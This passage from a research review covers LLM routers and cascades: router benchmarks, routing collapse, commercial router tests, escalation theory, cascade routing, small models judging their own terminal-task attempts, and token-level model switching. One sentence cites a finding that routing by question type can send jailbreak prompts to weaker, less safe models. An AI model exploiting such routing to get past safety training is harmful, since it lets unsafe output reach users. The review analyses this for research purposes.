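| Best model for each set of questions, chosen with hindsight | 73.1% |
| Oracle | 91.6% |

Avengers, the clustering method from the previous section, gained 3.9 points over the best single model, about a sixth of the oracle gap. A router given only the name of the set each question came from could have gained 5.1 points. The routers' gains are therefore no larger than we would expect if they could tell mathematics from programming but couldn't judge individual questions. Changing the encoder made little difference.

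The routers again did badly when few models had the right answer. On the 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, Avengers was correct 24.6% of the time.

### When routers stop choosing

A router that learns mainly which model is better overall may send almost every question to that model. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, studied routers that pick the model with the highest predicted score within a budget. As the budget grew, several routers sent nearly every RouterBench question to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model in the pool. An oracle that chose the cheapest of the equally good models would use GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the questions. Lai and Ye named this failure routing collapse, and *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, also uses the term.

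Ties between models make the overpayment possible. On 94.7% of the RouterBench test questions, models with different prices did equally well, so the cheaper one would have been the better choice. To find out why routers chose the expensive one, Lai and colleagues split each predicted score into two parts:

predicted score = the model's average score + an adjustment for this question

When two models did equally well, a router trained to predict scores preferred the more expensive one 97.6% of the time. With the averages alone, it did so 98.6% of the time, and with the adjustments alone, about half the time. The averages favour expensive models because those models usually score higher overall. Random errors in the adjustments make a router's choices less reliable without favouring expensive models. Nearest-neighbour routers also preferred the more expensive model, and the preference grew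 stronger as they used more neighbours.

The researchers' own router, EquiRouter, learns to rank the better model first and, when two models are equally good, the cheaper one. It matched the strongest model's accuracy at 89% of that model's cost on RouterBench and at 78% to 95% on three other benchmarks. Five of the seven earlier routers that predict performance did not match the strongest model on RouterBench at any budget, and the other two needed at least 97.5% of its cost. EquiRouter's advantage is in cost, and it scored about the same as the other leading methods in the main comparison in *The Routing Plateau*, which counted only accuracy.

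Routers can also default to the smallest model. Garg and Sagtani trained routers to choose among Gemma models of different sizes. The 2B model was the correct choice for 79.3% of the 3,000 test prompts, and all three versions of the router picked it almost every time. Removing some of the information about the prompt made no difference. On MMLU the router scored 54.1%, while Garg and Sagtani estimated that routing could reach at most about 82%.

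This kind of collapse can occur when the training data label each question with only one correct model. If that label is the same model 79% of the time, a router can be right 79% of the time by always choosing that model. A single label also leaves out any other models that were right. Shihab and colleagues instead trained their routers to predict a separate success probability for each model.

### Routers in products

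Routers moved into widely used products in 2025. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-5 and Hugging Face's HuggingChat-Omni as systems that choose a model in real time. Developers can use other routers to choose among models from several companies.

In August 2026, Wang, White and colleagues tested six of these routers in 14 settings on 800 questions and tasks from 17 benchmarks. For comparison, they used a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5, adjusting the proportions so that the cost was the same. The table gives the most accurate setting of each router:

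| Router | How it chooses | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Difference from random choice |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenRouter | Models its users call most for that type of task | $57 | 79.8% | −2.0 points |
| Microsoft Azure | Estimate of which model will give the best result | $52 | 79.3% | −2.2 points |
| Not Diamond | Estimated performance and cost | $27 | 77.2% | −4.1 points |
| vLLM Semantic Router | Most accurate model for the question's category | $69 | 80.9% | −1.0 point |
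| Nadir | Cheap or expensive tier, by cost and estimated performance | $120 | 81.1% | −1.4 points |
| Orca | Learning from the results of earlier questions | $29 | 71.0% | −10.5 points |

None of the 14 settings beat the random choice. Only the vLLM router's result was within the margin of error, and the researchers had set it up with their own training data. With a budget of $10 per 1,000 questions, the random choice scored 81.2%, higher than any of the settings, and 13 of them cost more.

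The random choice did well because Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less. Most of the possible saving came from finding a good cheap model, so a router could add little. Wang, White and colleagues also built their own router for the same two models, which used a 27-billion-parameter model to estimate each question's difficulty. That router was no more accurate than the random choice.

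The comparison somewhat favors the random choice, because the researchers picked its two models after testing 26 and some of the routers had no access to Gemini 3.7 Flash. But no router did better than a random choice between two models available to it. The bigger limitation is that the questions came from benchmarks, which may not resemble what people ask in practice.

Most of the routers also seemed to sort questions by type more than by difficulty. They sent nearly all questions from one benchmark to the same model. In five settings, questions needing longer answers tended to go to cheaper models, even though those questions were usually harder. This pattern makes sense for a router that factors in the price of each answer, since an expensive model costs least when the answer is short.

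*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* cites a finding that routing by type can also send jailbreak attempts, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to weaker and less safe models. According to the survey, a router also becomes outdated as the available models change, and less accurate when users ask questions unlike those in its training data.

### What could the question reveal?

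These failures don't prove that the question lacks the information a router needs. Shihab and colleagues separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- the oracle gap, which is what a chooser could gain if it saw which answers were correct;
- the gain of the best possible rule that uses only the information available before anyone answers, such as the question or a task label;
- the gain of a particular trained router on new questions.

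The best possible routing rule does at least as well as the best single model, because it could always choose that model, and no better than the oracle. A trained router can't beat the best possible rule that uses the same information, and it can do worse than the best single model.

To calculate the second quantity, suppose that the only information is a label marking 100 of the first section's 1,000 inputs as jigsaws:

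| | Inputs | Large model right | Small model right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jigsaws | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Other inputs | 900 | 850 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 830 |

The best rule sends the jigsaws to the small model and everything else to the large one, and gets 70 + 850 = 920 right. The label is therefore worth 2 points of the 3-point oracle gap. In general, the best accuracy possible with information *Z* is:

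average over inputs of the highest value, among the models, of P(model is right | *Z*)

With a handful of task labels, researchers can estimate these probabilities by counting and set an upper limit on the gain from any rule based on the labels. They can't do this with the full text of the question, because almost every question is different, so any estimate depends on assumptions about which questions are alike.

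The researchers applied these ideas to their pool of eight small models. In the table below, the baseline is the best single model for each test, and the gain is that of the most accurate router:

| Test | Questions | Oracle gap | Router's gain | Share of the gap | Extra correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 300 | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | 14.4% | 4 |
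| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 300 | 28.0 points | 2.6 points | 9.3% | 8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 200 | 20.0 points | 1.5 points | 7.5% | 3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 300 | 30.7 points | 2.3 points | 7.6% | 7 |

The router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap, but that is only three to eight questions per test. Shihab and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the gain from the best of 11 policies, adjusted for having picked the best. The policies were the eight single models and three routers, including the one in the table. The intervals started at zero and ended between 12 and 21 points, depending on the test, so the data are consistent with no gain or with a much larger one.

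A router can miss information in the question if its rule is too simple, its training goes badly, its labels are noisy, or it has too few examples. Shihab and colleagues' routers had little to learn from, with only 200 to 300 questions per test.

In *The Routing Plateau*, training on 13 times as many questions made only a small difference, so lack of data is a less likely explanation for its results. Wang, White and colleagues also found that ten times as much training data didn't help their router rank questions of an unfamiliar type by difficulty. They suspect that the router is limited by how much information a question contains about its own difficulty. These results make it less likely that a better router of the same kind would close most of the gap, but a different encoder or method might still extract information that these didn't.

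Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router more than the question, such as the beginning of a model's answer, because an attempt can reveal difficulties that the wording doesn't.

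## Can the small model's own answer show when to keep it?

A cascade runs the small model first and then uses its answer to decide whether to run the large one, whereas a router decides from the question alone. A low-probability answer, a failed test or disagreement among several samples can reveal an error that the question alone would not. Using this evidence often cuts costs and sometimes makes the cascade more accurate than the large model.

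### From an answer to a decision

A two-model cascade works in three steps:

1. The small model answers the input.
2. The system gives the answer a score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it escalates, which means that it runs the large model and returns that answer instead.

The easiest score to use when deciding whether to keep the small model's answer is the probability the model assigned to it, because getting it takes no extra computation. Measuring agreement among several sampled answers requires more runs. A separate verifier can check the answer, and on programming tasks the system can run tests. Developers usually choose the threshold for keeping an answer by trying different values on graded examples.

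If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and the cascade escalates 40% of inputs, the average cost is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 times the large model's. If the cascade escalates more than 90% of inputs, it costs more than using the large model alone.

Suppose this cascade uses the two models from the first section, so it keeps 600 of the small model's 1,000 answers. If those include 12 of the small model's 30 wins and 4 inputs that only the large model gets right, accuracy rises from the large model's 90% to 90.8%. Like a router, the cascade beats its large model only if the small model is more accurate than the large one on the inputs where the cascade keeps the small model's answer.

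Beating the small model is easier. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of grading student work, gives two conditions for doing so. The small model must do worse on the escalated cases than on the ones it keeps, and the large model must do better than the small one on the escalated cases. The second condition held in all three model families, where the large models' agreement with human graders on escalated cases was 0.17 to 0.26 higher than the small models', on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

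### The optimal rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for escalation. Let *q*ₛ and *q*ₗ be the small and large models' success probabilities on an input, and let *c* be the cost of running the large model, measured in accuracy. A *c* of 0.10 means that a run is worth paying for if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 points. Keeping the small model's answer is worth *q*ₛ, and escalating is worth *q*ₗ − *c*, so the system should escalate when:

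*q*ₗ − *q*ₛ > *c*

Consider two inputs:

| | Small model's success probability | Large model's success probability | Effect of escalating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First input | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Second input | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

With *c* = 0.10, the optimal rule escalates the first input and keeps the small model's answer to the second. No threshold on the small model's confidence can do this, even if that confidence equals its success probability. A threshold of 0.50 keeps the answer to the first input and escalates the second input. A threshold of 0.70 escalates both, and one of 0.20 keeps both answers.

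### When is confidence enough?

Confidence alone is enough if escalation gains the most on the inputs where the small model is least likely to be right. This is always true if the large model is equally likely to be right on every input. For example, if the large model has a 90% chance of being right on each input, the gain from escalating is 0.90 − *q*ₛ, which rises as the small model's chance of being right, *q*ₛ, falls.

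The large model's success probability can also vary, provided escalation still gains more on the inputs where the small model is less confident. Suppose the small model's success probability is 0.80 on an easy input and 0.40 on a hard one, and the large model's is 0.95 and 0.70. Escalation gains 0.15 on the easy input and 0.30 on the hard one, so it is still right to escalate the less confident answer first.

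Jitkrittum and colleagues used image classifiers to test three situations in which this order fails. In the first, the larger model was a specialist trained on every dog image in ImageNet but only a small percentage of the other images. The smaller model was often unsure about non-dog images, so a confidence threshold sent those to the specialist, which was even worse at classifying them.

In the second, the researchers gave random labels to the training images in some categories. Both models did badly on these categories, so sending their images to the larger model wasted computation. In the third, some categories had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger model coped better with the rare categories, and the smaller model's confidence did not fully reflect this.

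The optimal rule requires the large model's success probability, but running the large model to find it would defeat the purpose of a cascade. The researchers therefore trained a small network to estimate the difference between the two models' chances of being right, using the small model's output probabilities. In one version, the target was 1 if only the large model was right, −1 if only the small one was, and 0 otherwise. These learned rules did better than confidence in all three situations, though only slightly when the large model had trained on all the images. One of them overfitted when the specialist's errors were harder to predict.

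### Averaging answers or choosing between them

Some cascades beat their largest model partly by averaging their models' predictions. In *Wisdom of Committees*, Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) built cascades of image classifiers that average the predictions of every model run so far. Each cascade stops when the highest averaged probability reaches a threshold.

One cascade had four classifiers, an EfficientNet-B3 followed by three separately trained copies of the larger B5. It matched the accuracy of the still larger B7 with 5.4 times less computation on average. The first model was enough for 67.3% of the images, and only 5.5% needed all four. In video classification, a cascade scored 83.1% with 21% less computation than the largest single model, which scored 81.9%.

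Much of the accuracy probably came from averaging, as in the votes described earlier. Even without early stopping, the average of two B5 models matched B7 with about half the computation. When the researchers turned such averages into cascades, they chose thresholds that reduced computation while keeping accuracy about the same. So the higher accuracy is not good evidence that the confidence score found images on which a small model was better than a large one.

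A cascade that saves computation on average can also use more than a single large model on difficult inputs. One cascade matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B6 with an average of 4.1 billion operations per image, against B6's 19.1 billion, but it needed 25.9 billion when it ran every model. A different choice of models lowered the worst case to 15.0 billion and raised the average only to 4.2 billion.

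Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied cascades to commercial language models without averaging their answers. In their main example, the models read headlines and judged which way the price of gold was moving. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, scored each answer after training on examples of right and wrong ones. The cascade worked as follows:

1. GPT-J answers, and the system returns the answer if its score is above 0.96.
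2. Otherwise J1-L answers, and the system returns that answer if its score is above 0.37.
3. Otherwise GPT-4 gives the final answer.

The cascade was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4 and cost 80% less. It returned only one model's answer for each headline, so it could only beat GPT-4 by keeping a cheaper model's answer on some headlines that GPT-4 got wrong. On about 6% of the headlines, a cheap model such as GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong, so the cascade achieved at most about a quarter of the gain possible for an oracle that always picked a correct answer when one was available.

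Some of these wins may come from bad answer keys. For the headline "Gold off the lows after dismal U.S. GDP data", the cascade answered that the price was going down and was marked correct, while GPT-4 was marked wrong. But "off the lows" usually means that a price has recovered from its lowest point, so the key is doubtful.

Like a router, the scorer needs graded examples that resemble the questions it will be used on. Judging answers on the headlines was easier to learn than judging answers to arbitrary questions, because the task was narrow and had four possible answers.

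### What should the score measure?

More recently, *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested nine scores on five benchmarks with a pool of eight language models. At each budget, it compared the best two-model cascade with the best single model that cost no more. Averaged over budgets, the cascades did 2.1 to 8.2 points better, depending on the score and benchmark.

These gains are not over the most accurate model in the pool, which is too expensive for most of the budgets. Some of the gain comes from making use of budgets that fall between the models' prices, which randomly splitting inputs between a cheap and an expensive model would also do.

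Bouchard therefore derived a formula for how much a score improves on escalating the same number of inputs at random. Let *a*ₛ and *a*ₗ be the two models' accuracies. Let *D*ₛ be the probability that the score is higher on a random input the small model gets right than on a random one it gets wrong, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing. Let *D*ₗ be the same probability for the large model's right and wrong answers, still using the small model's score. Averaged over all escalation rates from 0% to 100%, the gain is:

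gain = *a*ₛ(1 − *a*ₛ)(*D*ₛ − ½) − *a*ₗ(1 − *a*ₗ)(*D*ₗ − ½)

For the two models with accuracies of 83% and 90%, suppose *D*ₛ is 0.80. If *D*ₗ is 0.60, the gain is 0.141 × 0.30 − 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.033, or 3.3 points. If *D*ₗ is also 0.80, the gain is only 1.5 points, because low scores then mostly mark questions that are hard for both models.

Simulated scores had the same weakness. Bouchard created scores with a *D*ₛ of 0.90, above the 0.63 to 0.80 of the real confidence scores, and varied how much they reflected the question's difficulty for the other models. As they reflected it more, the gain over random escalation fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 on MMLU. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it fell from 3.2 points to −1.8, which is worse than escalating at random.

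Two of the nine scores were trained to predict the difference in correctness between the models, the approach Jitkrittum and colleagues had tested on images. One, which used embeddings of the question and answer, gave the largest cascade gains on three of the five benchmarks. But on MMLU it gave the smallest gain, 2.3 points, compared with 3.9 for the average uncertainty of the answer's tokens.

Allowing a cascade to use three, four or five models instead of two raised average accuracy in only 17 of 135 comparisons, by at most 0.43 points. With the simulated scores that depended least on shared difficulty, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks, so scores like these could make longer cascades worthwhile.

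### Combining a router with a cascade

An ordinary cascade always starts with the small model and runs the others in a fixed order. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, removed both restrictions. Their method, cascade routing, considers every set of models it could run and estimates the value of each:

value = expected quality of the best answer − λ × total cost

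The weight λ sets how much cost matters. The system runs the cheapest new model in the best set, updates its estimates in light of the answer, and chooses again. In one of the researchers' examples, the small model has an expected quality of 0.5 and costs 0.5, and the large one has an expected quality of 0.8 and costs 1. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring uncertainty in the estimates, the values are:

| Models to run | Expected quality | Total cost | Value |
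|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Large only | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.65 |

The system starts with the large model. If the answer looks so bad that its estimated quality drops to 0.1, stopping is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, while also running the small model is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. The system therefore runs the small model and returns its answer. An ordinary cascade cannot correct the large model's error this way, because once it runs the large model, it always returns that model's answer.

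How much this flexibility helps depends on the quality estimates. The table shows average scores over a range of budgets:

| Method | Repairing software (SWE-Bench, ten models) | Mathematics and programming (Qwen models) | Reasoning questions (Gemma models) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixture of single models | 40.5 | 45.2 | 54.1 |
| Router | 40.5 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| Cascade with fixed thresholds | 38.5 | 47.0 | 56.2 |
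| Cascade routing | 54.2 | 58.2 | 59.7 |

In the software experiment, the system could always determine whether an attempted repair had succeeded by running the benchmark's own tests. Cascade routing gained almost 14 points over the mixture of single models. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that writing a test for a bug is often easier than fixing it, but tests written by developers would be less reliable than the benchmark's own.

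The fixed thresholds did badly even with these perfect tests. Each attempt scored either 0 or 1, so the cascade could only accept every answer or keep running models until one passed. It could not identify tasks that were too hard to be worth another attempt.

In the second test, the Qwen models specialised in mathematics or programming, and the system had access to each question's type. Looking at the answers gave no improvement over using a router alone. In the third test, the system had to estimate quality from token probabilities, and cascade routing gained only 1.3 points over the router.

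Later systems also combine the two approaches. CRE-Router, a 2026 system described in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, groups questions into clusters before any model answers, then adds a cascade.

### Do small models recognise their own successes?

A small model may solve a long task if it can try many times, but a system still has to recognise which attempt worked. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) studied this with tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. It compared two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models for such tasks.

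Each model attempted every task 32 times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded on 72.8% of attempts and Tmax-9B on 55.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. GLM-5.2 solved 92.0% of the tasks at least once and Tmax-9B solved 84.0%, a smaller gap of 8.0 points.

Those higher figures assume an oracle that recognises a successful attempt. To find out how well the models could do this themselves, Suvarna and colleagues had each one score the records of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts, and then took the attempt with the highest score:

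| Method of choosing | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Oracle | 85.0% | 56.2% |

As judges on TBLite, the small models recovered 28% and 31% of the difference between random choice and the oracle, while GLM-5.2 recovered 53%. Even when GLM-5.2 chose among 32 small-model attempts, the result was less accurate than a single attempt by GLM-5.2, which succeeded 72.8% of the time on TBLite and 62.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

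On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but scored 31 of the 32 as successes. A cascade that relied on those scores would almost always keep a failed attempt.

The models' predictions before starting a task were also too optimistic. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and GLM-5.2 by 13. A cascade can correct for a constant overestimate by raising its threshold, but not for a prediction that doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times.

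The judges in this study read only the records of the attempts. A judge that wrote and ran its own tests might do better, given the gains on SWE-Bench.

### When an attempt can change the task

Web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser, pose two further problems for cascades. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) compares six ways of showing a page to an agent running on the same model, such as a text description, a screenshot or both. The study does not route between small and large models, but both problems also affect routing by size.

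The first problem is a shortage of training examples. The natural label for a router is the cheapest mode that completed the task, so a task that every mode fails has no label. The best single mode succeeded on only 2.2% to 35.6% of tasks, depending on the site and model, which left between 15 and 97 labels to divide among six modes. Weak agents therefore provide the fewest training examples, although their users would most want help from a router.

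A weak agent may also have less to gain from routing than the study's title suggests. As the success rate fell, fewer tasks could be completed by more than one mode, so a router had fewer chances to choose among successful modes. These tasks also had the least reliable labels. In one set of repeated runs, about half of them changed outcome at least once, compared with 2.9% of the other tasks.

The researchers also tested a cascade that ran a cheap mode first and escalated to a more expensive one when the agent reported low confidence. It nearly always did better than random escalation at the same cost. But it never beat using the more expensive mode for every task, because that mode was rarely worse on the tasks the cascade left to the cheap mode.

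The second problem is that an agent's first attempt can change the website. If the small model posts a comment and then reports low confidence, the large model may post it again. If the small model deletes something by mistake, the large model may be unable to finish the task. With an ordinary question, a failed first answer wastes only time and money.

Wei, Wu and colleagues did not measure this effect. They calculated the cascade's results by combining separate runs, so the second mode never had to deal with changes made by the first. They did find six successes that agents got credit for only because earlier runs had changed a site. The terminal study avoided this problem by starting each attempt in a fresh environment, which is rarely possible on a live website.

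### Switching models within one answer

A system can also switch models in the middle of an answer. A long solution contains many routine words that a small model can write, and a few choices that determine the direction of the reasoning. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a router to find those choices, using DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

They created the router's training data in four steps:

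1. The large model writes a full solution.
2. At each point in the solution, the small model predicts the next token. If it matches the large model's token, the label is "small".
3. If the tokens differ, the large model continues from the small model's token to the end of the sentence.
4. A third model compares this sentence with the original one. If they mean the same, the label is "small". If the reasoning has changed direction, it is "large".

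The two models' tokens differed at 10.8% of the 7.6 million positions, but the difference changed the reasoning at only 4.9%. Writing "Let us" instead of "Let's", for example, does not change the reasoning. It did count as a change when the large model wrote that 9999² was hard and rewrote the expression, while the small model began to state the result.

The router is a network with 56 million parameters. After the small model predicts each token, the router estimates the chance that the token would change the reasoning, based on the token itself and the small model's probabilities and internal state. If the estimate is above a threshold, the large model replaces the token, and the small model continues from there.

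| | AIME (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | Average | Average active parameters per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model, 1.5B | 12% | 9% | 8% | 10% | 1.5 billion |
| Single model, 14B | 48% | 38% | 44% | 43% | 14 billion |
| Token-level switching | 55% | 39% | 44% | 46% | 5.6 billion |
| Large model, 32B | 57% | 45% | 46% | 50% | 32 billion |

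The combination used the large model for 11–15% of tokens and reached 92% of the large model's accuracy. On AIME, it averaged 218 seconds per problem, compared with 498 for the large model. Routers that chose one model for the whole answer scored 29–31% on average, even when they used about 14 billion active parameters per token.

The small model scored 8% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably failed to finish many of its answers. Some of the gain over the small model may therefore come from helping it reach an answer at all.

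Token-level switching did not beat the large model, partly because the labels count any departure from the large model's reasoning as an error, even when the small model is right. In the example, the small model began to state that 9999² = 99,980,001, which is correct. Training on these labels teaches the router to imitate the large model with less compute, but doesn't reward it for keeping the small model's reasoning where that reasoning is better.

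*CITER* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used labels that favour the small model whenever its next token matches the correct answer, whatever the large model would write. If only the large model's token matches, the label favours the large model. This would happen if, when asked who painted *The Starry Night*, the small model began with "Claude" and the large one with "Vincent". If neither token matches, the system completes the answer from the small model's token and checks whether the completed answer is right. The method used up to 27% less compute than an earlier token-level router at the same accuracy.

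*Tandem* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work on an answer between two models, and it did beat the large one. A 32-billion-parameter model writes a short outline of the goal, plan, relevant facts and first steps, and a 7-billion-parameter model finishes the solution. A classifier uses the small model's uncertainty to decide whether the outline is enough or the large model should add to it. On the MATH benchmark, the pair scored 2.56 points higher than the large model's 80.9%, using 59% as much computation.

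The 8,192-token limit on each answer may have contributed to this gain, because reasoning models often write more than that on hard problems. In the same study, Qwen3-32B scored 69.5% by itself, less than the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's 76.9%, which suggests the limit cut off some of its answers. Repeating the comparison with a higher limit would show whether the outline improves the reasoning or mainly helps the models finish within the limit.
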